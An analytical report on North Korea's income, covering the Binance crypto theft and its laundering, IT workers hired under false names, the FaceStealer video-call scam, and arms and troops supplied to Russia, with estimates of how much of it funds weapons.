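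Issuers have to freeze stolen stablecoins before the thieves swap them for ether. According to the figures in Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026), the hackers took at least $2.2 billion in USDT, so Tether's first freeze caught less than half of it. They also took about 195,000 ether from two of Binance's Ethereum wallets, but TRM Labs soon found that the hackers held more than 420,000. Some of the difference came from wallets on other networks, but the FBI also saw the hackers converting other stolen assets into ether.

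Exchanges can still freeze any stolen bitcoin and ether that reach them, which is why the FBI published the addresses. But the hackers choose when to send the coins to an exchange, and they can launder them first.

### From a freeze to a refund

A freeze stops tokens from moving but doesn't settle who owns them. On 12 November the Justice Department announced that a court had allowed it to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money, according to Greig (2026), *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*. On 23 November it began a forfeiture action for over $1.1 billion, which is in USDC according to Casiano (2026), *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto*. Forfeiture would transfer ownership to the government, which could then pass the money to the victim.

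These sums overlap because the forfeiture action covers assets that the Justice Department had already restrained as part of the earlier freezes. The department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives the broadest total, over $2.9 billion that the United States has helped to freeze, seize or return, but does not break it down into those categories. A day earlier, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that Binance would not confirm how much it had received back.

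The Kelp DAO case suggests that a refund can take a long time. In May a federal court stopped Arbitrum's governing body from handing over the frozen ether because people with nearly $877 million in unpaid court judgments against North Korea had claimed it, according to ThreatCluster's *Court Freezes $71 Million in Ethereum Linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group*. These creditors argue in effect that whatever North Korea steals becomes its property, which they can collect. Similar claims could delay Binance's refund, but they would not help North Korea, which loses the use of the money as soon as someone freezes it.

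### The laundering so far

The hackers first scattered the money. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets in the first few days, with funds moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. No team could do this by hand, and several security companies have described the laundering as automated.

The hackers were slower to convert the largest holdings. After the Bybit theft, they had turned more than four-fifths of the ether into bitcoin within two weeks. Nine days after the Binance theft, Elliptic had traced only about $175 million into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, while the stolen bitcoin and most of the ether had not moved (EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026)). The hackers may have been waiting for attention to fade or found it hard to swap so much at once.

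The hackers moved the funds faster in the third week. By 20 November they had moved 488,000 ether out of its earlier wallets, according to CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026). They had also put 2,310 bitcoin, worth $149 million, through coinjoins, a form of mixing that combines many people's payments into one transaction. About 90% of that bitcoin went through in four days.

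iFynx's *Where Is the $6.3B Stolen From Binance?* (2026) reports that by 28 November the amount sent through coinjoins had reached $342 million. More than $600 million had passed through THORChain, a service that swaps tokens between blockchains without a central operator. Some of the money probably went through both, so together they handled between 17% and 27% of the stolen money that had not been frozen.

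None of this shows that North Korea has been paid. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, says that TraderTraitor usually hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers at once, for a lump sum or a percentage. If TraderTraitor took a lump sum this time, North Korea already has its money, and later seizures and price falls will hurt only the launderers. A percentage deal seems more likely for most of the haul, because launderers would want a steep discount for taking on that risk and few could pay for billions of dollars' worth of tokens up front.

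### How much North Korea may be able to spend

On 30 October TRM Labs estimated that the hackers held 18,270 bitcoin and more than 420,000 ether, worth $2.4 billion in total, which have no issuer that could freeze them. Subtracting that and the $2.9 billion stopped so far from the $6.36 billion leaves about $1.06 billion that the hackers had moved elsewhere or that is unaccounted for. The hackers probably still hold much of this. Donnelly counted $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze, $0.93 billion more than TRM Labs did, which would explain nearly all the missing money.

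Prices have fallen since. At the prices CoinLab has listed:

- 420,000 ether × $1,596 = $0.67 billion
- 18,270 bitcoin × $58,410 = $1.07 billion

The $2.4 billion would then be worth $1.74 billion, or 28% less. The launderers' cut is the most uncertain part. In *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, Owen and També (2026) describe outsiders buying stolen tokens from North Korea at a discount, which surely varies with the risk. The table uses the Bybit estimate's assumed cuts of 20% and 50% and shows what remains after each step, in billions of dollars.

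| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| After freezes, seizures and returns | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| After leaving out money moved or unaccounted for (low estimate only) | 2.40 | 3.46 |
| After a 28% fall in prices (low estimate only) | 1.74 | 3.46 |
| After a launderers' cut of 50% (low) or 20% (high) | 0.87 | 2.77 |

Both ends of the range are unlikely. The low estimate assumes that North Korea gets nothing from the $1.06 billion, but its launderers rarely lose that much. After the Kelp DAO theft they laundered about $220 million that nobody had frozen, and only $1.7 million was still identifiable in the hackers' first wallets, according to the news site Parameter. The high estimate leaves out the 28% fall in prices, which came before the hackers had sold most of the tokens. Applying that fall to the full $3.46 billion gives a middle range of about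 $1.25 billion to $2.0 billion. A recovery in prices would raise this range, and further seizures would lower it.

North Korea will also have to wait for the money. Owen and També cite an analysis by ZeroShadow, a company that investigates such thefts, that found North Korea laundered $1 billion in the four months after the Bybit theft. At that rate of $250 million a month, laundering the remaining Binance money would take 10 months at the reduced prices or 14 months at its original value. The launderers could work faster if they have expanded since 2025, but they might charge more for handling so much.

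### In proportion to North Korea's economy

Lee puts the stolen sum at about 22% of North Korea's GDP in 2025, but nearly half of the money is frozen. The middle range of spendable proceeds is 4% to 7% of GDP, which is still about three to four times the country's recorded exports for 2025. It would arrive as foreign currency, which North Korea finds hardest to earn.

The Binance theft accounts for half of the $12.8 billion that TRM Labs counts as stolen by North Korea since 2017. Five of the 100 thefts in that count, from Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin, make up 71% of the money. The Binance theft also makes up 86% of the $7.4 billion stolen in 2026. The other thefts that year came to about $1.04 billion, about half of what North Korea stole in 2025. They include $387 million from the exchange Bitget in September and about $290 million from Drift, a trading platform.

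TRM Labs attributes 85% of the value stolen in cryptocurrency hacks worldwide in 2026 to North Korea, up from 7% in 2020. One huge theft inflates both the 2026 share and the year's total.

### Does fast freezing work?

American officials present the response as a success. A. Tysen Duva, who heads the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said it had helped halt about half of the theft immediately. Stopping $1.8 billion within 40 minutes is an improvement on the response to earlier thefts. Two months after the Bybit theft, companies had frozen less than 4% of the money, and nobody noticed the Ronin theft for six days.

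However, the share frozen depends on which coins the thieves take. Bybit lost mostly ether, while Donnelly's figures suggest that the Binance hackers took at least $3 billion in USDT and USDC, which their issuers can freeze. The issuers probably froze most of what they could. At Kelp DAO, the authorities had to rely on Arbitrum's council and froze only about a quarter of the stolen funds. Hackers who expect a freeze within 40 minutes will also try to swap their stablecoins sooner, or take bitcoin and ether first.

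By contrast, Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Lee that North Korea could still gain billions of dollars even if investigators recovered about half of the money, and that this leaves Kim Jong Un with less reason to compromise over nuclear weapons. "Billions" may be slightly too high after fees and falling prices, but the comparison with Bybit supports his main point. The Binance theft was 4.4 times as large as the Bybit theft and, even after the freezing, left the thieves with 2.5 times as much.

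Even if issuers had stopped nine-tenths of the money, North Korea would have kept $636 million before fees, slightly more than ICAN's estimate of its nuclear spending in 2019.

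## IT workers hired under false names

A few thousand North Korean programmers work remotely for foreign companies under false names, and the state takes much of their pay. The MSMT estimates that they earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. North Korea's hackers stole more than that in the same year, but the programmers earn ordinary wages from employers who usually don't know they are paying North Koreans. On 28 October 2026, the day before the Binance theft, the US Treasury sanctioned ten people and one company over this work.

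### How the scheme works

Most of the workers live in China, Russia or North Korea. They find jobs through freelance platforms and recruiters, posing as citizens of countries such as Japan, Ukraine or the United States. They invent some of these identities and borrow, buy or steal others. Helpers abroad increasingly open the accounts, attend the interviews or meet the employer in person, while the North Koreans do the work, according to IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning by several governments.

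An American company usually posts a laptop to a new remote employee and expects it to connect from inside the country, so a helper in the United States receives the laptop and keeps it running at home while the worker controls it from abroad. Investigators call a house with many such machines a laptop farm. The wages often go to someone else's bank account, whose owner keeps a fee and passes on the rest. A bank screening the payment sees only an ordinary employee's name.

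The UN order to send North Korean workers home does not affect programmers who work from inside North Korea. The MSMT says the country is expanding its capacity to base IT workers there, with help from Chinese and Russian telecoms companies that have improved its internet connections.

### How many there are and what they earn

The MSMT published these estimates of the number of workers in October 2025. They describe early 2025.

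| Location | IT workers |
| --- | --- |
| China | 1,000–1,500 |
| North Korea | 450–1,200 |
| Russia | 150–300 |
| Laos | 20–40 |
| Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania | Fewer than 45 in total |
| Cambodia | Unknown |

The total is roughly 1,600 to 3,100. The MSMT calls its figures conservative. The UN Panel of Experts estimated in 2023 that 3,000 to 10,000 IT workers were abroad.

Each worker has to bring in at least $10,000 a month, and the best can earn up to $100,000. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* gives typical earnings as $3,500 to $10,000, but in the MSMT's account $3,500 is only the lowest target that one manager in Russia set. The MSMT gives the average for workers abroad as $10,000, and says those in North Korea may earn about the same. At that rate:

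- 1,600 workers × $10,000 × 12 months = $192 million a year
- 3,100 workers × $10,000 × 12 months = $372 million a year

The MSMT's headcount therefore supports only the bottom of its income range. To earn $800 million a year, 3,100 workers would have to average about $21,500 a month each. The few cases with figures suggest that most earn much less. One team in Laos probably made about $1.2 million in the 16 months to June 2024, or $75,000 a month. The MSMT names at least six members, so they averaged at most $12,500 a month each. The top of the range is plausible only if there are many more workers than the MSMT counted, as the older UN estimate would allow. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 2026) nevertheless gives a figure of "nearly $800 million" for 2024.

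Workers normally owe half their income to the organisation that sent them, and the government, managers and partners take further cuts, so some workers keep as little as 5–10%. If the MSMT's estimate refers to gross pay, half of it would be $175 million to $400 million. The organisations that receive the money include the army, the munitions industry and the ministry responsible for atomic energy. They spend some of it on weapons and some on construction and consumer goods.

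More workers may not bring in proportionally more money. Russia planned to take 350 to 1,800 North Korean IT workers in 2025, many on student visas. One Vladivostok company agreed to pay 25 of them an average of at least $1,200 a month, about an eighth of the usual quota. If all 1,800 earned that much, they would add only $26 million a year. They could earn more by also taking Western jobs under false names.

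38 North considers the MSMT's work among the most detailed on the subject but criticises it for treating the workers as an extension of North Korea's hackers, when many of the workers may mainly be programmers who earn wages. It adds that the MSMT describes many ways of moving the money without showing how they fit together, which makes it hard to tell which middlemen matter most. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence, because many footnotes cite only information from an unnamed member state.

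### Charges, searches and sanctions

In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against two American men, several North Koreans and several Chinese nationals. Prosecutors say that between 2019 and 2026 the two Americans hosted laptops and helped North Korean workers use false documents. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that these workers allegedly earned more than $3 million from about 70 American companies, including some in healthcare and cybersecurity. That averages about $43,000 per company, which suggests that many of the jobs were short or part-time. The charges are unproven, but American courts have already imprisoned other helpers and convicted at least one serving soldier who let the workers use his identity.

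A few weeks earlier, federal agents had searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and remote-control devices. Each laptop could represent a company that had hired a North Korean, an FBI official said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026). If every device supported a job paying $10,000 a month, the searches would have cut off $22 million a year, or 3% to 6% of the MSMT's estimate. The real loss is probably smaller, because one worker often holds several jobs and North Korea can recruit new hosts. The FBI says recruiters look for Americans who are short of money.

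The Treasury's October sanctions targeted the people who manage the workers and move their pay. The company on the list, First Financial and Technical Development Center, allegedly managed millions of dollars earned by North Koreans in Russia. Six of its workers had brought in at least $750,000 since 2025, according to *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026). A man on the list who leads a team in Russia had sent at least $500,000 home since 2024.

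The Treasury also sanctioned two Russians whom it accuses of laundering the money. Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (2026) reports that one of them, Vitold Obertas, has converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency and carried out at least $1.25 million in other currency deals since January 2025. Greig instead reports at least $3.5 million in cryptocurrency. Either total is about 1% of the lowest estimate of the workers' annual income.

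Australia and the European Union imposed North Korea-related sanctions in the same month, according to Reuters' *US sanctions N. Korean network accused of defrauding businesses* (2026). Such sanctions do little direct harm to people in Russia and North Korea who have no American assets. The sanctions lists are more useful to exchanges and payment companies, which can close the accounts of anyone named.

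### Access, data and other people's accounts

A programmer usually needs access to an employer's code and internal systems, and that access can be worth more than the salary. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, told the MSMT that extortion by these workers had increased since late October 2024. Workers who had just lost their jobs threatened to publish their former employers' source code and other data, or to give it to a competitor. The FBI says paid helpers have also made threats in person.

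Some workers have helped steal cryptocurrency, as in the Munchables theft. According to 38 North, the MSMT also links IT workers to thefts from the lending service Onyx DAO and the Turkish exchange BTCTurk.

There is less public evidence of workers stealing technology for weapons. In late 2024 one worker used at least 12 identities to look for jobs in Europe and the United States, especially with European defence companies and governments. These applications do not show that the worker obtained anything secret. Ryugyong Technology Company combined IT work in China with attempts to buy drone parts, and its staff had diagrams of missile guidance circuits. The MSMT does not say that the diagrams came from an employer. It thinks the company's IT income probably paid for some of its purchasing.

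The clearest case of stolen technical data involves a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. In June 2025 the Justice Department said that someone abroad working with such a scheme had opened the company's files, including data covered by American arms export controls.

The scheme also leaves North Korea with accounts that can remain usable after a job ends. One group in China that belongs to North Korea's atomic energy ministry held accounts for freelance work, payments and email under identities from nine countries, including Argentina, Egypt and Romania. Such accounts could also help North Korea buy online services, including rented computing power, though the MSMT's evidence concerns jobs and payments.

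Employers outside the West have hired these workers too. In 2023, the same group got work with a regional hospital network in China, which put patients' data at risk. China hosts more North Korean IT workers than any other country. South Korean police are investigating a suspected North Korean whom a private company hired last year, the first such case they have disclosed (Park, 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*).

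### FaceStealer

North Korean hackers also use false identities to steal directly. Greig reports that they took more than $400 million in cryptocurrency over 18 months in a campaign that the FBI calls FaceStealer. The hackers exploit the trust between people who know each other, whereas the IT workers use strangers' identities.

The hackers take over a victim's messaging accounts and invite the victim's contacts to a video meeting. Because they can read old conversations, the invitation can sound convincing. When a contact joins, the hackers play recordings of earlier victims so that the meeting looks full. They then fake a technical fault and offer a "fix" that contains malware. They also record the new victim's webcam so they can play the footage to the next group of contacts.

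In November 2026 the FBI disrupted the servers behind the campaign and obtained a warrant to seize more than 900 of these webcam videos. The hackers sometimes used AI to create fake videos of well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry, but they often did not need to because they had recordings of real people. FBI officials do not know whether the hackers used FaceStealer to get into Binance.

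The campaign brought in an average of about $267 million a year. Analysts' yearly totals for North Korea may already include some of these thefts, so adding the full amount to those totals could count some thefts twice.

### How North Koreans use AI tools

AI companies have published evidence of North Koreans using their models to hack and to get jobs. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that North Korean users, some linked to a hacking group called CryptoCore, had used its models to debug code and to research cryptocurrency and hacking tools. The MSMT reports that TraderTraitor has also obtained accounts for ChatGPT and for the Chinese model DeepSeek.

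In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to invent professional backgrounds, pass coding tests and do the work once hired. Some could not write basic code or professional English without help. If that is common, North Korea no longer has to train every worker for years before they apply for jobs.

Evidence that the workers use AI also comes from outside the AI companies. The Treasury says First Financial helped workers use AI to get hired. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI in its job interviews. The AI companies can see only what happens on their own services, so they can't detect a worker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer.

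It is unclear how much AI has increased the workers' income. The MSMT estimates that they earned slightly less in 2024 than in 2023, when AI tools were weaker, though employers had also become more alert by 2024. Its figures do not cover 2025 and 2026, when the tools were better.

North Korean workers may also be looking for jobs at AI companies. Mandiant lists AI among the sectors they target, and found that they had built an AI web application for a project in the United Kingdom. Neither that finding nor the defence contractor's case involves a frontier AI developer. Such developers hire many programmers and have valuable secrets, so it is reasonable to suspect that North Koreans have applied to them, but this is not evidence that any were hired.

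### Steady income on a smaller scale

By the best estimate, North Korea might be able to spend $1.25 billion to $2.0 billion from the Binance theft. At the MSMT's estimated rates, North Korea's IT workers would need one and a half to six years to earn that much, including the share they keep.

Wages are easier to plan around than theft, however. North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024 by Chainalysis's count, while the workers' income fell only modestly. Wages are also harder to cut off, because investigators have to find the jobs one at a time, whereas a single order to a stablecoin issuer can freeze hundreds of millions of dollars.

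The income could still grow. The FBI says North Koreans increasingly win jobs and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. Income would then depend less on the number of trained North Koreans than on the number of employers they can deceive.

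## Arms and troops for Russia, and how the sources of income compare

The IT workers' wages are small compared with the value of what North Korea has supplied to Russia. From August 2023 to the end of 2025, North Korea sent shells, missiles and soldiers worth perhaps $11 billion. By Chainalysis's count, North Korean hackers stole $6.75 billion in the nine years to the end of 2025. But outsiders have confirmed payment for only a small part of the Russian trade, so theft may still have given North Korea more money to spend.

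### Shells, missiles and soldiers

The first shipments reached Russia in August 2023 and large deliveries began a month later, according to The Insider's *North Korea supplied Russia with military aid worth up to $14.6 billion*. Most of the cargo is ammunition for the Soviet-designed guns that both armies use. Russian ships carry it to ports in the Russian Far East, and trains then take it towards Ukraine. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) also reports deliveries of at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024 and more than 200 vehicles, including long-range guns and rocket launchers.

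Estimates of how many shells North Korea has sent Russia vary widely. One MSMT government thinks Russian ships delivered as many as 9 million rounds in 2024, while the Open Source Centre estimates 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. South Korean military intelligence now puts the total above 15 million, according to Chatham House's *North Korea’s military partnership with Russia has consequences far beyond Ukraine* (2026).

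The South Korean number seems to be converted from a count of containers. SOFX's *South Korea Says North Earned Up to $13.8 Billion Supplying Russia* (2026) equates more than 33,000 containers of military supplies with over 15 million 152 mm shells, or about 455 shells per container. Guseinova (2024), in *Putin's Partner*, assumes 276 per container, which would lower the total to 9.1 million. Ukrainian officials told reporters that about half of the North Korean shells were defective. Russia needed them anyway. RUSI's *Brothers in Arms* calculates that 5.2 million rounds could be 40% of the ammunition available to Russia.

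North Korea began sending soldiers in October 2024, and some fought in Russia's Kursk region that winter. A South Korean state institute counts more than 20,000 people in four deployments, including engineers, according to Defence Blog's *North Korea earned billions from Russia arms transfers*. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that about 6,000 had been killed or wounded by February 2026, The Moscow Times reports.

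Russia reportedly pays about $2,000 a month for each soldier, a fifth of what an IT worker is supposed to bring in. Guseinova added the $4,600 bonus that Russia offers recruits:

- 20,000 soldiers × ($4,600 + 12 × $2,000) = $572 million a year

This assumes that Russia pays North Koreans on the same terms and that their government keeps all the money. The institute's own projection is very close, at $560 million a year.

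The deliveries are continuing. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence reported that a North Korean missile unit of about 90 people had begun deploying to western Russia, where Moscow expects it to have up to 120 missiles. President Zelensky said that another 30,000 to 50,000 soldiers might follow, but Kim Yo Jong denied this. South Korean intelligence sees preparations but no sign that a deployment is imminent.

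### What Russia gives in return

Russia pays partly in food and fuel, including oil delivered above the UN cap. According to the MSMT, two sanctioned North Korean banks use rouble accounts for payments at a bank in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. The accounts make it easier to buy from Russia, but a parts dealer in China would probably prefer yuan or dollars.

The military technology is harder to trace. Russia has supplied at least one Pantsir, a vehicle that shoots down aircraft and drones, along with jamming equipment and the knowledge to use it. A naval version of the Pantsir, worth about $20 million, is now on one of North Korea's new destroyers, and the two countries have started making attack drones together, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea made $22 billion arming Russia* (2026).

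Better missile accuracy may be the most valuable gain. Early in the war, Ukrainian sources found North Korean missiles landing one to three kilometres from their targets, and about half of the first 50 reportedly failed. Chatham House reports that by early 2025 they were landing within 50 to 100 metres. One MSMT government attributes better guidance to data that Russia sent back after firing the missiles. Russian parts or better targeting information could also explain the improvement. North Korea could not have bought this experience, since nobody else was firing its missiles at modern air defences.

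There is less evidence that Russia has helped with nuclear weapons. Lee (2026), in *러시아-우크라이나 전황과 북러 관계 진행 현황*, a brief for the Asan Institute in Seoul, judges that Russia is still cautious about sharing the technology for making warheads. North Korea had also carried out all six of its nuclear tests and flown its first solid-fuel intercontinental missile before the arms trade began.

Payment in technology avoids both financial sanctions and export controls. There is no transfer of money to block, and export controls do not work when the government that should apply them is the supplier.

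### What the trade is worth

Neither government has published a price, so analysts count containers in satellite images, assume what is in them and multiply by an assumed price. Guseinova, who works at a university in Seoul, shows each step of her estimate for the period up to October 2024:

1. About 20,000 containers had gone to Russia. She assumed that 95% of them, or 19,000, held ammunition.
2. If 85% of these held 152 mm shells, at 276 per container, and the rest held 122 mm rounds, at 528 per container, the total was about 6 million rounds.
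3. She priced 152 mm shells at $300 to $1,000 and 122 mm rounds at $150 to $500. The low prices reflect the age of the stock, much of it from the 1970s and 1980s, and the high ones are what new Russian ammunition costs.
4. She added 100 ballistic missiles at $1.5 million to $3 million each, and a few anti-tank systems.

The result is $1.72 billion to $5.52 billion. Nearly all of the spread comes from the price of a shell.

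The most detailed later estimate is by Lim Soo-ho of the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a state think tank affiliated with South Korea's intelligence service. In March 2026 he estimated that North Korea earned $7.67 billion to $14.4 billion from military support to Russia between August 2023 and December 2025. All but about $620 million of this was for weapons, according to *North Korea earns up to $14.4 billion from military support to Russia*.

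Newspapers have credited a figure of $13 billion to South Korean intelligence, but it is probably Lim's estimate, so it should not count as independent confirmation. hromadske's *North Korea has earned roughly half its GDP bankrolling Russia's war effort* traces the figure, through the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, to a South Korean "intelligence research institute", and the amounts for weapons and troops match Lim's. The Moscow Times says the weapons range of $7 billion to $13.8 billion covers 2025 alone, but SOFX says it covers the same 29 months that Lim used.

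KIDA, the think tank that estimated the cost of the nuclear programme, reached about $20 billion for a shorter period. Bloomberg Economics published the largest number, up to $22 billion, in August 2026. This is North Korea's foreign income from all sources over four years, as prm.ua's *Kim Jong-un “earned” $22 billion thanks to Russia’s war against Ukraine* (2026) shows. Several headlines, including Ekonomichna Pravda's *КНДР заробила 22 мільярди доларів на допомозі Росії у війні* and one from Euromaidan Press, treated it as the amount Russia paid. For the Russian part, Bloomberg cites an estimate of up to $14.02 billion from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank.

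| Estimate | Period | What it covers | $ billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guseinova | August 2023 to October 2024 | Weapons | 1.7–5.5 |
| KIDA | July 2023 to March 2025 | Weapons, technology and labour | About 20 |
| INSS | August 2023 to December 2025 | Weapons and troops | 7.7–14.4 |
| CSIS | 2022 to 2025 | Weapons, troops and other cooperation | Up to 14.0 |
| Bloomberg Economics | 2022 to 2025 | All foreign income | Up to 22 |

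KIDA's estimate is the hardest to defend. It values the weapons at $19.2 billion and counts about 21,000 containers sent by sea, according to online.ua's *North Korea earned almost $20 billion from Russian arms supplies*. That is about $914,000 per container, or $3,300 per shell if each container held 276 shells. A new Russian shell costs at most about $1,000. KIDA thinks more weapons may have gone by land and air, but these would have to be worth several times the sea cargo to justify the estimate.

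Lim's range is better supported. At Guseinova's prices, 33,000 containers of 152 mm shells would be worth $2.7 billion to $9.1 billion. Nikkei's account also includes about 250 ballistic missiles, which would add $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion. CSIS values the heavy artillery at $2.38 billion. The total is $5.5 billion to $12.2 billion, which is somewhat lower than Lim's $7.05 billion to $13.78 billion for weapons but mostly overlaps with it.

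### What North Korea has received

These figures all estimate what the weapons were worth, and Russia may have paid less or may still owe some of it. Lim could confirm only $580 million to $1.5 billion in compensation, which he gives as 4% to 19.6% of the total. The low figure is the smallest payment divided by the largest estimate of the total ($0.58 billion ÷ $14.4 billion), and the high figure is the largest payment divided by the smallest estimate ($1.5 billion ÷ $7.67 billion).

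The Insider reports that sensitive technology and precision components make up the other 80% to 96%. Lim, as quoted by Defence Blog, says only that most of the compensation has "highly likely" taken this form or will do so in the future. The 80% to 96% is therefore what remains after subtracting the goods that satellites and observers can see, and it could include technology, cash, unpaid Russian debts, and discounts that make the bill smaller than Lim assumed.

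Even a low price would have been a good deal for North Korea. Sanctions forbid everyone from buying its weapons, so its stock of forty-year-old shells had little value unless it fought a war itself.

### A temporary windfall?

*NK's economic growth is 'temporary' thanks to Russia-Ukraine war, study says* (Park, 2026) summarises a second paper by Lim, published in October 2026. Lim estimates that the trade was worth about $11 billion up to the end of 2025 and expects it to reach $16 billion by the end of 2026 if it continues at the same rate. He calls this a "temporary windfall". In his view, recent growth has come mostly from heavy industry and construction, and the arms factories will become useless as soon as Russia stops ordering.

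Lim also argues that ordinary North Koreans are paying for the boom through an "inflation tax". When a government prints money to cover its spending, prices rise and people's cash buys less. Between early 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, the market price of rice rose by about 600%, and the price of a dollar in won rose to seven and a half times its earlier level. The exchange rate had hardly moved after the trade bans of 2017. If Russia had paid billions of dollars in cash and the money had reached North Korean markets, the won should have lost less value. Its collapse suggests that the state either received little hard currency from Russia or kept it away from traders while printing won.

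PISM agrees that a ceasefire could reduce or end the cooperation in its current form. Guseinova adds that the two economies are a poor match in peacetime, because Russia already has plenty of the coal and metals that North Korea sells. Recorded trade between the two countries was only $34.4 million in 2023.

Chatham House expects the partnership to outlast the war, citing the 2024 mutual defence treaty and the first road bridge between the two countries, which opened in September 2026. Russia may also want to refill its depots after a ceasefire, and North Korea will want to refill its own, which would keep some of the factories busy. But neither the treaty nor the bridge commits Russia to buying millions of shells a year, so Lim is probably right about the income. North Korea will keep the gains in missile accuracy and battlefield experience after the orders stop.

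### Income by source

The table compares the main sources of income in millions of dollars a year. The Russian figures are yearly averages for the 29 months that Lim's first paper covers. The last column shows recorded exports in full, confirmed compensation from Russia, crypto theft after 4% is frozen and launderers take 20% to 50%, and the half of IT wages that goes to the organisations that sent the workers.

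| Source | Period | Value before deductions | Received or spendable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded exports | 2025 | 469 | 469 |
| Weapons and troops for Russia | August 2023 to December 2025 | 3,200–6,000 | 240–620 |
| Crypto theft | 2025 | 2,020–2,050 | 970–1,570 |
| IT workers | 2024 | 350–800 | 175–400 |
| Total | | 6,000–9,300 | 1,850–3,060 |

Russia is the largest source by value, at more than half of the total. Theft is the largest, at roughly half, when counting only what North Korea is known or likely to have received. Cash for the soldiers could narrow that gap, since Lim's confirmed compensation includes only visible goods. Full payment for them would add as much as $560 million a year.

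The table leaves out the FaceStealer campaign, because the theft totals may already include it. It also omits labourers abroad and smuggled coal, for which there are no good recent figures, so the true totals are higher. The first two rows overlap little, because the recorded trade with Russia is far too small to include the weapons.

In 2026, by contrast, the Binance theft alone may yield $1.25 billion to $2.0 billion, though part of that will arrive in 2027. At Lim's projected rate, North Korea will also supply Russia with about $5 billion worth of weapons and troops in 2026.

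### How much of the weapons programme does theft pay for?

Officials often say that hacking pays for about half of North Korea's missile programme. The claim comes from Anne Neuberger, then the American deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, who made it at a public event in May 2023. In July 2022 she had said "up to a third". Lyngaas's *Half of North Korean missile program funded by cyberattacks and crypto theft* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the new figure to CNN. Neuberger did not explain how American officials had calculated it, according to NK News' *Cybercrime funds half of North Korea’s missile program, US official says*. One expert suggested that the share had risen because other income was shrinking, in which case theft need not have increased.

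Neuberger had been talking about missiles and about all cyber activity, but the claim soon changed as others repeated it. In July 2023 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Timothy Haugh, the nominee to lead the National Security Agency, how much of the missile programme stolen cryptocurrency had paid for. He replied that he didn't have "a specific number". Warren then said that, by the best estimates, stolen cryptocurrency had paid for about half of the nuclear programme, according to a transcript from the Office of Senator Warren (2023).

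A second figure, 40%, comes from the UN Panel of Experts' report of March 2024. An unnamed member state told the Panel that illicit cyber activity funded 40% of North Korea's programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Another state said it brought in about half of the country's foreign currency. These claims are different, though people easily confuse them. A country can earn half of its foreign currency from theft and spend none of it on weapons.

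The Panel was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks from 2017 to 2023 worth about $3 billion, or about $430 million a year, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *UN experts investigate alleged North Korean cyberattacks valued in the billions*. ICAN's estimate of nuclear spending in 2019 and the cost of the 2022 missile launches add up to between $960 million and $1.19 billion, so a year's thefts would equal 36% to 45% of that. The match with 40% may be a coincidence, since it holds only if all the stolen money went to weapons and none went to launderers' fees.

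Neuberger's figure is also possible. At KIDA's prices, the missile launches of 2022 cost $340 million to $565 million. A third of the $1.65 billion that North Korean hackers stole that year would be $550 million, enough to pay for almost all of them. This arithmetic would therefore support a claim of 50% or nearly 100%.

No calculation can establish what share of missile spending comes from theft, because money is interchangeable. Suppose a state earns $1 billion from theft and $1 billion from exports, and spends $500 million on missiles and $1.5 billion on food, fuel and machinery. An accountant could attribute all of the missile spending to the thefts, or none of it, without changing any payment. It is more useful to ask what the state would cut if the thefts stopped. If the leadership protects its missiles, as Kim seems to have done after the trade bans, it would cut food, fuel and machinery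 instead.

Money in North Korea is somewhat less interchangeable than this example suggests, because ministries and military units earn and spend much of their own foreign currency. Some stolen funds have gone directly to arms dealers, and the atomic energy ministry has its own IT workers. But even a complete list of such cases would not show how much theft had added to weapons spending, because Kim can reduce an organisation's other funds when its hackers do well.

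The percentages also depend on whether the total cost includes domestic labour and materials. If it does, theft could pay for all the imported parts and still cover only a small share of the total.

Theft cannot explain how North Korea developed nuclear weapons. By the end of 2017, when the nuclear tests and the first intercontinental missile launches were over, its known thefts came to less than $200 million, under 2% of the known total to date. It had paid for that work while it could still sell coal and textiles. Stolen money could have contributed much more to the solid-fuel missiles and enrichment plants that followed.

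## What the same money would buy in frontier AI

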